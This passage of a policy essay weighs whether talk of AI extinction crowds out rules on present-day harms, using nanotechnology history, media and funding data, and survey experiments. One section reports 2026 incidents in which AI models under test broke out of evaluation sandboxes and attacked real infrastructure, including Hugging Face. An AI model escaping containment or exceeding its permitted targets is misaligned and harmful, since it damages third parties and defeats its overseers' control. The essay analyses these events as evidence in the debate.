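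The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The value of an hour's work on a danger is roughly the harm multiplied by how much the hour reduces its probability. Suppose a disaster would kill a billion people. If an hour's work lowers its probability by one in a trillion, it saves 0.001 lives on average, so an hour spent checking medical implants that saves 0.01 lives is better. If the hour instead lowers the probability by one in ten billion, it saves 0.1 lives and is better than checking implants. Roache is therefore right that remoteness alone doesn't decide which danger to work on, but neither does severity. The choice depends mainly on whether work done now changes the probability, and for a machine that nobody can yet describe, it may not.

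Nordmann and Rip support their claim about neglect with examples. They cite more than 100 papers and reports on the ethics of nanotechnology but do not estimate how many would have covered deep-brain stimulation if nobody had been writing about mind reading. Nanotechnology ethics had grown quickly partly because the technology sounded revolutionary, so without the futuristic topics the whole field might have received less attention.

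The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald took a position between them. He accepted that speculation about future technologies has a place if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he classed it as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. For a regulator, this would mean that a speculative scenario can justify commissioning a study more easily than imposing a ban.

### Grey goo and toxic particles

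With nanotechnology, a far-future fear and an ordinary safety question reached the same officials at the same time. The fear was "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny machines copy themselves without limit and destroy the environment. The safety question was whether very small manufactured particles, of the kind already going into consumer products, could harm people's health or the environment.

In Britain, comments by the Prince of Wales in 2003 led to banner headlines about self-replicating robots, a member of the official working group recalled in Physics World. That year the government commissioned a study of nanotechnology from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at a workshop for the study thought such robots were likely to be physically impossible.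 Some experts there wanted more work on the risks of nanoparticles and nanotubes, which might be hazardous in unpredictable ways.

The final report, published in 2004, treated the two dangers very differently. Semiconductor Digest's *Latest UK findings call for caution, regulation, research* notes that grey goo ended up in an appendix. For particles, the report made detailed recommendations:

- Regulators should treat chemicals in the form of nanoparticles or nanotubes as new substances.
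- Nanoparticles used as ingredients in consumer products should go through a full safety assessment.
- Manufacturers should publish ingredient lists that identify them.
- Nobody should release free nanoparticles into the environment, for example to clean up pollution, until researchers know more.

Some of this later became binding. The European Union's 2009 cosmetics regulation requires manufacturers to label nanomaterials in the ingredients list and to notify the European Commission before selling many products that contain them. No major regulator appears to have written comparable rules for self-replicating machines, so regulation can't be credited with the absence of grey goo.

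Rip and van Amerom, in *Emerging de facto agendas surrounding nanotechnology*, attribute the decisive shift towards particles to a report that the reinsurance company Swiss Re published in May 2004. The report strongly linked the risks of nanotubes to those of asbestos, which had already cost insurers a great deal of money. Rip and van Amerom also confirm that people who demanded precaution had pictured the dangers in terms of grey goo. The headlines came before the study that recommended rules on particles, so the grey goo story may have helped to start the inquiry, but the comparison with asbestos determined what people worried about afterwards.

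Campaigners cited both the distant and the immediate dangers of nanotechnology. The ETC Group, an organisation critical of new technologies, complained that the industry was pretending the problems behind the "royal concerns" lay far in the future or in science fiction. The group said governments had already mishandled nanoparticle safety, and demanded a binding international convention for evaluating new technologies.

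Regulators and ethicists also shifted their attention at different times. British advisers gave priority to nanoparticles in 2004, and in 2008 the Rathenau Institute's *Ten lessons for a nanodialogue* advised the Dutch government to separate the broad debate about nanotechnology's social impact from the more urgent discussion of its risks. Yet in 2009 Nordmann and Rip were still complaining that ethicists were too futuristic. Ethicists' discussions are therefore a poor guide to what regulators are doing.

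Officials could separate the two dangers fairly easily because the dangers had little in common. Particles were already in products, and toxicologists knew how to test them. The self-replicating machines did not exist, and many experts doubted they ever could. The dangers of AI are harder to separate, because a single model can help a criminal today and, according to the extinction narrative, also be a step toward catastrophe.

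### Wishful worries and criti-hype

Worrying about a technology can promote it. In 2019 the historian David Brock wrote of "wishful worries", which Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote as "problems that it would be nice to have", in contrast to the real suffering of the present. For example, someone who worries about what to do when employers can read thoughts has assumed that the thought-reading machine will work. The term fits AI only in part, because nobody would find extinction nice to have. It fits to the extent that the worry assumes extraordinary success in engineering.

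The historian of technology Lee Vinsel introduced the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on hype and feeds it. The critic accepts a promoter's claims about what a product can do but treats them as cause for alarm instead of hope. The critic gains an audience, and the promoter gains apparently independent confirmation of the product's power. Brock's term describes the assumptions behind a worry, and Vinsel also explains who benefits from it. Nordmann and Rip had noticed part of this in 2009, when they wrote that nanotechnology's most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical reflection on it.

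Vinsel's concept of criti-hype can apply to complaints about present-day harms as well as warnings of extinction. Critics of a social media company produce it when they accept the company's boast that it can control its users' behaviour. A critic of biased hiring software could do the same by overstating how well the software reads character.

Applying either term to a worry doesn't show that the worry is mistaken. A critic has to show that the technology is unlikely to do what the worriers assume before calling something a wishful worry. Otherwise the critic repeats Nordmann's foreshortening in reverse, by treating a doubtful capability as impossible.

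### What studies of AI narratives have found

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) applies these ideas to AI by following public warnings from prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018. Galanos calls them "expanding experts" because they were authorities in other fields and their knowledge of AI was questionable. The study orders their press statements by date and traces them into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. It finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

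This is some of the better evidence that the extinction narrative reached governments early, but, as usual with work on documents, it doesn't show why officials used the narrative. An official who quotes a famous physicist may have been persuaded by the physicist, or may have wanted a striking opening for a report the ministry was going to write anyway. Galanos's complaint about expertise was also specific to its period, since by 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, were giving the warnings themselves.

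The press matters because most people have no independent way to judge claims about AGI. Watters's *Expecting AGI* (2026) examines which expectations about AGI American national newspapers express, how often, how these have changed, and how AGI comes to look credible and urgent. Watters also argues that talk of AGI draws deliberation away from the present and towards futures defined by a few people. Newspapers can show what readers saw, but evidence of this shift would have to come from records of deliberation, such as committee agendas.

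*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three camps through one text from each. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents those who fear extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of present-day harms. The paper examines how each text describes the future, society, the role of science and technology, and how much people can still change.

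MIRI expects catastrophe without drastic international action, Andreessen expects prosperity if governments keep out of the way, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist. One analysis concluded that all three texts are deterministic. It usefully examined the critics by the same method as the people they criticise, but "deterministic" is a strange word for texts that all say the outcome depends on what people do next. The label hides the more useful question of whether these conditional claims are true.

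One text per camp is also very little evidence. MIRI's position is extreme even among people who fear extinction, many of whom, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, estimate that survival is more likely than not. Oldenburg and Papyshev match the three narratives to policies in several countries, but they say they cannot explain how the ideas reach policymakers, and they suggest interviews as a next step. Until someone does them, a resemblance between a manifesto and a law shows only that the two are compatible.

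Bareis and colleagues asked how well the academic literature on AI and existential risk supports its predictions. They searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, they had 81 papers in English that dealt mainly with the topic. At least two of the three authors read each paper.

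They found that many papers defined AI by comparison with human beings, that a considerable share brought in consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine would acquire it, and that many calculated probabilities for events nobody has observed. One paper put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5 per cent. They argue that such numbers look precise and cast their author as an expert. Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development needs to continue, such as chips, electricity, investment and political support. They conclude from this that the predicted futures are closer to wishful worries than to plausible developments that policymakers must treat as a priority.

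The criticisms of the papers are often persuasive, but they don't fully support the conclusion. Weak arguments for a danger don't show that the danger is unlikely. The search left out books, blogs and technical reports, where much of the debate takes place, and Bareis and colleagues observe that critical voices seem to publish elsewhere. The search also ended two years before the incidents of 2026. Finally, Bareis and colleagues assume that resources spent on one future inevitably come from another, but they did not examine any budgets.

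Researchers also disagree about who promotes which narrative. Bareis and colleagues write that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev use Andreessen as their example of the opposite camp, which regards warnings about existential risk as an obstacle. Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading fits Andreessen's manifesto better. Grouping together everyone who talks about the far future makes it impossible to tell which narrative produced a given rule.

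### The race as an expectation

The race narrative is conditional, like the extinction narrative: if a rival country leads in AI, it gains lasting power. Countries already compete over chips, researchers and markets, but the claim that the winner's advantage will last is a forecast. It could be wrong if rivals copy the leader's methods within a few months or if several countries reach similar capabilities at about the same time.

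The race narrative also follows van Lente's steps, and more smoothly than the extinction narrative does. Governments become obliged to provide money and remove obstacles, and companies to stay ahead. The protected space is freedom from rules that might slow the work. Oldenburg and Papyshev point to the American executive order of 2025 on AI leadership, which called on the country to "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". In their reading, the order treats regulation as a possible hindrance to American supremacy. They also cite Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Once governments had invested on that basis, they needed the investments to pay off and the promises to be fulfilled.

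The forecast of an AI race is as hard to prove wrong as the forecast of extinction. Leaders can credit speed if their country stays ahead and call for more speed if it falls behind. The race has no set end, so there is no date by which they would have to admit that the forecast was wrong. The narrative can also be partly self-fulfilling, because a government that hears its rival is racing has a reason to start racing too.

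The extinction and race narratives combine inside companies. Jacob Coxon said on leaving Anthropic that staff there understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would behave as responsibly. This reasoning makes fear of extinction a reason to build AI faster. Anyone who dismisses the extinction narrative as speculation about the far future should ask whether the race narrative is speculation too, including when it appears as ordinary economic or security policy.

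### "Far" and "speculative" in 2026

Critics have used "far" and "speculative" almost as synonyms, but a danger is far if it will come late and speculative if there is little present evidence for it. An asteroid due in 200 years is far, but the evidence for it could be strong. An invention announced for next spring could still be speculative.

Warnings of AI catastrophe are mostly no longer about the far future. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent refers to the next decade, which is well within the planning period of a power station or a pension. Insiders could be wrong about the date, as people in the field have been before, but regulators can no longer dismiss their warnings as predictions about another century.

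It is harder to judge whether "speculative" is a fair description. In 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that models from several developers had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" and into real companies without being asked. Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training while they investigated, although Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

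These events weaken what had been the strongest part of Nordmann's argument. In 2007, nothing like the enhanced humans under discussion existed to be studied. Investigators can now examine logs of what a model did, which network it entered and which safeguard failed. Nordmann's own test also counts against his argument, since companies are spending heavily on systems that would help build their successors. This makes AI more like global warming, where people could study a present trend and ask how to change it. Galanos's objection to commentators from outside the field is also weaker now, although it still applies to many of the people who repeat the warnings.

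The incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, so the models were already attempting attacks when they went beyond their permitted targets. They are good evidence that containment failed and that a model can pursue a task in ways its developers did not allow. They are much weaker evidence for the rest of the chain, that a future model would want to disempower humanity or be able to. Somebody who moves from the attack on Hugging Face straight to extinction is still foreshortening the conditional, although the "if" now has better support.

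The probabilities are also judgements, which nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's figure is close to the second, but the survey came four years before the break-ins, so researchers evidently reached such numbers without the new evidence. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more worried, which could reflect what they know about the systems, or which people stay and get promoted at a company founded on this concern.

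The argument about opportunity costs also still holds, but it applies to fewer rules than before. A company whose systems an AI agent has broken into has already been harmed, whatever happens in the next decade. Rules on how developers isolate models during tests, and on how quickly they report an escape, would help that company and also address one step in the extinction narrative. Rules against discrimination in hiring don't address any step in that narrative, so people who work on them still have to compete for officials' time.

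## The claim that extinction talk crowds out rules on present-day harms

Officials have limited time for AI, and people who fear extinction compete for it with people who want rules on hiring software or deepfakes. Critics of the extinction narrative say that it takes enough of that time to leave the public with weaker protection. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Attention to AI is limited.
2. Extinction talk takes a share of it.
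3. Regulators follow attention when they decide what to regulate.
4. Governments therefore make fewer rules on present-day harms than they otherwise would.

A sincere warning about extinction takes up as much of a hearing as a cynical one, so the argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed a version that depends more on companies. In it, extinction talk attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they recommend self-regulation, turns public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to draft rules for AI that doesn't exist yet. The simpler argument could still hold even if extinction talk had no effect on investment or on executives' influence.

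The simpler argument also has a gap, because extinction talk could take attention from something other than present-day harms from AI. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that each person has a "finite pool of worry". They argue that AI resembling Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films, is a "charismatic" threat that attracts more worry than the evidence justifies. In their account, this threat draws worry away from climate change. They also allow that humanity's collective pool might expand, and they do not estimate how much worry AI deserves.

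### Who makes the argument

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an article replying to them, quotes their call for "serious discussion about actual risks, and action to contain them". Others have since made the same argument, though they disagree about the danger of a doomsday.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects more of the extinction argument than the other critics do. In 2025 Mueller argued that AI is a continuation of ordinary networked computing, that AGI is a myth, and that governments should deal with particular applications. On this view, extinction talk can only waste officials' time, because the danger isn't real.

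In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out AlgorithmWatch's position, which takes long-term risks seriously and rejects AGI only as "the sole focus". They object to the "outsized attention" and money that superintelligence receives. Unlike Mueller's version of the argument, AlgorithmWatch's would still hold if AGI turned out to be possible, because a real danger can receive too much attention.

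In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. Tobacco executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives, Kayser-Bril argues, talk about future harm to make current harm look small. Kayser-Bril writes that policymakers used to mean proven problems when they spoke of AI risks. In September 2023, however, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning that company heads had signed that May, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

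In that speech, a politician paired a grave warning with a weak remedy, but this doesn't show that the warning caused the weakness. The history is also more complicated than Kayser-Bril suggests. A White House report in October 2016 discussed superintelligent AI and concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy. Galanos found similar warnings in European, British and American policy documents from before 2019. Officials therefore knew of the idea years before the companies supposedly introduced it, and had mostly not acted on it.

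In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) blames promises about AI as well as warnings, and argues that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and military AI. If that is right, a government could stop talking about extinction and still neglect present-day harms.

### When a smaller share is still more

Extinction talk can reduce the share of attention that present-day harms receive and still leave them with more attention than before. Suppose that the total attention given to AI is T, all of it devoted to present-day harms. Extinction talk then arrives, the total rises to T′, and a share x goes to extinction. Present-day harms now receive (1 − x)T′, so they lose only if

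(1 − x)T′ < T.

If T is 10 and x is 0.3, the break-even total is 10/0.7, or about 14.3. If the total rises only to 12, present-day harms get 8.4, which is less than the original 10. If it doubles to 20, they get 14, which is more than before, although their share has fallen from 100 to 70 per cent.

Even if attention to present-day harms has risen, extinction talk may have crowded them out, because they might have received more attention without it. Suppose that AI gets 10 units of attention, all for present-day harms, and that ChatGPT alone would have raised this to 18. With extinction talk as well, the total rises to 20, of which 6 go to extinction and 14 to present-day harms. Present-day harms then get 4 units more than before but 4 fewer than they would have had without extinction talk, which added 2 units and used 6. Extinction talk leaves present-day harms no worse off only if it brings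 in at least as much attention as it uses.

Newspaper readers can easily increase the total attention they give AI by reading about it instead of football. But a legislature has a fixed number of sitting days. If a committee has 10 days for AI and can't get more, total attention (T′) stays at 10, and each day spent on extinction leaves one fewer for other AI issues. If the share spent on extinction (x) is 0.3, present-day harms get 7 days.

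The number of hearing days for AI isn't fixed, though, because committees can take days from other subjects. Congressional committees held four AI hearings in a single week in September 2025, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). Limited capacity is more likely to matter later, when a few staff who understand AI have to draft the bills and party leaders have room for only one AI bill in the session. Adding a section on catastrophe may well then mean dropping one on AI in hiring.

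Extinction also competes with other topics for committee time. A witness from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified at three House hearings on AI within three months. The hearings covered competition with China, federal versus state rules, and the government's own use of AI. Members sometimes raise several concerns in one meeting. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), members moved between fears of destruction, sexual images made from people's likenesses, and civil servants who may be giving sensitive data to chatbots.

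Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so present-day harms were on the agenda. Leach read about 15 hours of testimony and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead because they carry American values. Leach argues that these ideas pushed aside current harms, including automated scams against older people.

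In one hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that the company hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't do so. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also accepted much of the warning about AI, and thought superhuman systems might be only a couple of years away. But he didn't accept the pause in development that many of the people issuing the warning wanted, saying "I don't think it's going to happen".

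Leach's findings suggest that promises and the race narrative may crowd out present-day harms more than extinction talk does, but Leach didn't measure this. Leach looked specifically for ideas about progress and for the industry's picture of the public interest, which made those ideas easier to find than fear. The paper doesn't report how much time each subject received. The industry's exact share of participants is also uncertain, because the paper lists ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in one place and 21 witnesses in another.

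### Public concern

Extinction talk could crowd out present-day harms in what the public worries about, what the press covers, where money and staff go, and what governments enact. The best evidence is about the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

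Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about extinction. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome. "Capability" meant how likely they thought AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it. This question might confuse an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so the second experiment separately measured the likelihood of the outcome within ten years and the size of its impact if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

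The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
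| Extinction risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Extinction risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
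| Immediate harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently make people take immediate harms less seriously, and in the first experiment they also made people see AI as more capable of causing those harms. Across the groups in the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than extinction and AI as more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of the two about equally.

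The second experiment produced one result that suggests distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A critic would predict this, as a lost job may look smaller beside the end of humanity. But the third experiment, which was larger, found a small change in the opposite direction.

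The design also makes distraction hard to detect. A participant can give 8 out of 10 to both extinction and biased hiring, because the scales don't force a choice. The main results therefore show how seriously people took each danger, but not which one they would address if they could address only one. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also much less exposure than following months of news. Hoes was cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

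Even a perfect experiment on the public would not settle whether extinction talk draws regulators away from present-day harms. Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing, agencies decide which experts to hire, and lobbyists and advisers have access to officials that ordinary newspaper readers lack. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

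### Media coverage

Extinction takes up a small part of the news about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 16,312 English-language articles that described some negative effect of AI. They came from national news outlets in 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. One article could fall into several categories.

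| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images and child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category was fairly broad and included loss of control that led to war or cyber conflict. Outlets on the political right covered it more than outlets on the left (9.1 per cent compared with 6.8 per cent).

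Articles on extinction made up 7.2 per cent of coverage of AI's harms. Even if every one of them had replaced an article on something else, the loss would have been about one article in fourteen, and total coverage of AI's harms would have had to grow by only about 8 per cent to offset it. Allaham and colleagues cite several studies that found a sharp increase in AI coverage, so present-day harms almost certainly got more coverage in absolute terms.

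The count has some weaknesses. GPT-4o sorted the articles, and in a test sample it put about 15 per cent of the harms into a wrong and irrelevant category. Paywalls and dead links excluded most of the articles on the original list. The average over almost three years hides the spring of 2023, when extinction was suddenly prominent and Congress was beginning to hold hearings. However, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) supports the finding that present-day harms dominate. It compared news with research papers and found that journalists put more weight on tangible harms to society.

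In late 2023 Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to those who fear extinction than to their critics, complained that both sides were asserting their case without checking it. He compared Google searches before and after that spring's warnings about AI. Searches for algorithmic bias and for most critics of present-day harms had held steady or risen. Several critics, including the linguist Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, were gaining Twitter followers faster than before.

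Grunewald then tried to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. In his statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and with falls of 0.3 for copyright and about 0.1 for "AI ethics". Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no outside factor, such as a product launch, pushes several kinds of search up or down together, which Grunewald admitted was false. People also search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

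Neither set of figures reaches 2026, when attention to extinction first ebbed and then surged. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described how people had moved on from the warnings of 2023 and started using AI to plan children's birthday parties. Six months later, according to Axios, Jacob Coxon's resignation post passed 110 million views. Extinction's share of coverage in September 2026 was presumably far above 7 per cent. If it was 50 per cent, total coverage would have to double for present-day harms to lose no coverage.

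### Money and staff

If regulators simply followed the public and the press, they would put present-day harms first. The premise that regulators follow attention can therefore support the crowding-out claim only if it means the attention of a narrower group, such as the executives, scientists, donors and advisers who have regular access to officials. The best way to look for that group's influence is to examine money and staff.

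Grunewald checked whether organisations that work on present-day harms found it harder to raise money after the spring of 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms but gave no deadline.

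These figures rule out little beyond a sudden collapse in funding. Grunewald looked at only two foundations and three recipients. Foundations may take months to decide on a grant, so some decisions could have preceded the warnings. Organisations this small could also grow quickly and still lose influence to richer rivals.

Loi and colleagues point to a large gap in funding. They report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. That is about 250 times the Ford Foundation's larger grant to the Algorithmic Justice League. But this money crowds out civil rights work only if that work would otherwise have received it, and a donor who took up AI because of extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic research or malaria nets. A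 shortage of skilled people is more likely to cause crowding out, since a researcher who can test a model for deception could often test it for bias instead.

The best example that supporters of the claim give of influence on officials is a staff placement. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy through a series of "Insight Forums". A donor's concerns could plausibly reach a legislature's agenda this way, and surveys of the public would not detect it. But we can infer little from the placement about its effect on the agenda. One of the nine forums dealt with what the organisers called "doomsday scenarios", while others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. To show that the fellowship shifted attention, someone would have to compare the agenda with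 what Heinrich's office would have proposed without it.

### Enacted law

Laws matter most to the argument, but the evidence about them is the hardest to interpret. Grunewald relied mainly on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which came a few months after the wave of extinction warnings. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangers from the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League and a critic of extinction talk, called it comprehensive. Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights.

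The order is good evidence that officials could hold both concerns at once. We can't infer much from it about how well people were protected, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The same is true of the bill, which had no legal force when it was introduced. Swoboda and colleagues add a case from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. Concern about catastrophic risk evidently didn't stop him from acting on deepfakes, though legislators had still spent part of their session on the vetoed bill.

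Extinction talk faded between 2023 and early 2026, which allows a rough test of the claim. If the talk had been holding back rules on present-day harms, those rules should have come faster once it faded. American states enacted almost 150 AI laws in 2025, which fits. But by then far more people were using AI, and chatbots and deepfakes had hurt more of them, so legislators had reason to act regardless of extinction talk. In Washington, meanwhile, proposals for federal preemption put pressure on state protections, and the race narrative explains this at least as well as the crowding-out claim does.

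*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents on AI from 1 to 3 for how fully they covered each of 24 kinds of risk. Researchers could use such scores to check more systematically whether documents that cover catastrophe cover discrimination less fully than similar documents that leave catastrophe out.

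A count of AI documents would need careful interpretation. A document gets credit for several sentences of clear description, even if it doesn't require anyone to do anything. The collection also typically leaves out general laws that apply to AI. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the same American civil rights law with or without software, so the count will understate existing protection against present-day harms. It may also miss the most important kind of crowding out, in which an agency moves its investigators from discrimination cases to frontier models without any change in the law.

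### Are the two concerns complements?

The main reply to the crowding-out claim is that work on one danger helps with the other. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a danger as large as extinction leads people to consider many ways AI could do harm, including ordinary ones, and that rules on current systems may also reduce the risk of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) supports the second point by arguing that existing AI can worsen other threats to humanity without ever becoming superintelligent. If so, someone who fears extinction should want to regulate today's systems because of the risk those systems themselves pose.

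Futrelle (2026) made a political form of the reply in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which urged readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Futrelle and Lennard, whose article appeared the same day, both distrust the companies, but Futrelle treats the warnings as a reason for strong rules and Lennard treats them as a diversion. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of claims about AI, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think that talk of extinction distracts from present-day harms, both for individual opinion and for the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, safety campaigners and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since the executive order of 2023, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

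Loi and colleagues accept that work on extinction risk and work on present-day harms could in theory inform each other, but they argue that this stops when people rank dangers by expected value, multiplying the chance of an outcome by its size. If extinction would mean the loss of countless future lives, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any number of biased decisions. The calculation also leaves out rights, because it treats a violation of someone's dignity as one more quantity that a larger one can outweigh. Loi and colleagues conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other".

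This is a strong objection to a regulator who decides that way, and it would apply even to people who have never heard of longtermism. Without counting any future people, Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade implies 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive now. But officials rarely fund risks in ranked order until the money runs out. Governments run road safety programmes and nuclear deterrents at the same time, and a minister who thinks nuclear war is the worse danger doesn't abolish speed limits. Loi and colleagues show that some advocates' reasoning would justify neglecting present-day harms, but they would still need to show that officials have adopted it.

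They also argue that protecting human rights can help prevent extinction. In their account, rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity is then unable to deal with existential threats. They call this chain about as plausible as extinction through misaligned AI and say longtermists neglect it. If they are right, a consistent longtermist should spend more on protecting rights, and the dispute is partly about which causes of extinction are realistic.

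Some rules address both extinction risk and present-day harms, while others address only one. A duty to report serious incidents can cover both a model that escapes from a test and a chatbot that encourages a child to harm herself, if legislators define "serious" broadly enough. A rule that applies only above a compute threshold would not cover a small model that ranks job applicants. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the two concerns can also conflict over training data. A developer worried about bias might spend heavily on removing prejudiced and abusive text, but some accounts of how AI could cause extinction imply that this would do little to prevent it. A regulator with one team of technical inspectors would have to choose whether the team checks the data or tries to make the model escape in a given month.

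## The claim that extinction talk opens the way to regulation

Fewer than one in eight of the AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025 became law. Many bills fail without anyone defeating them, because few legislators have heard of the problem or the session ends first. Some people think a warning of extinction can help some of these bills pass, including ones that also protect people from ordinary harms.

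### Kingdon's three streams

Political scientists often study such openings with a model from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon built on an older theory of organisations as "collections of choices looking for problems", as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts. In that theory, a solution often exists before anyone has a problem for it to solve. Kingdon's model has three streams, which flow more or less independently:

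- In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should deal with. A disaster, a worrying statistic or complaints about an existing programme can bring this about.
- In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, mostly out of public view. They discard those that seem unworkable, unaffordable or contrary to widely held values.
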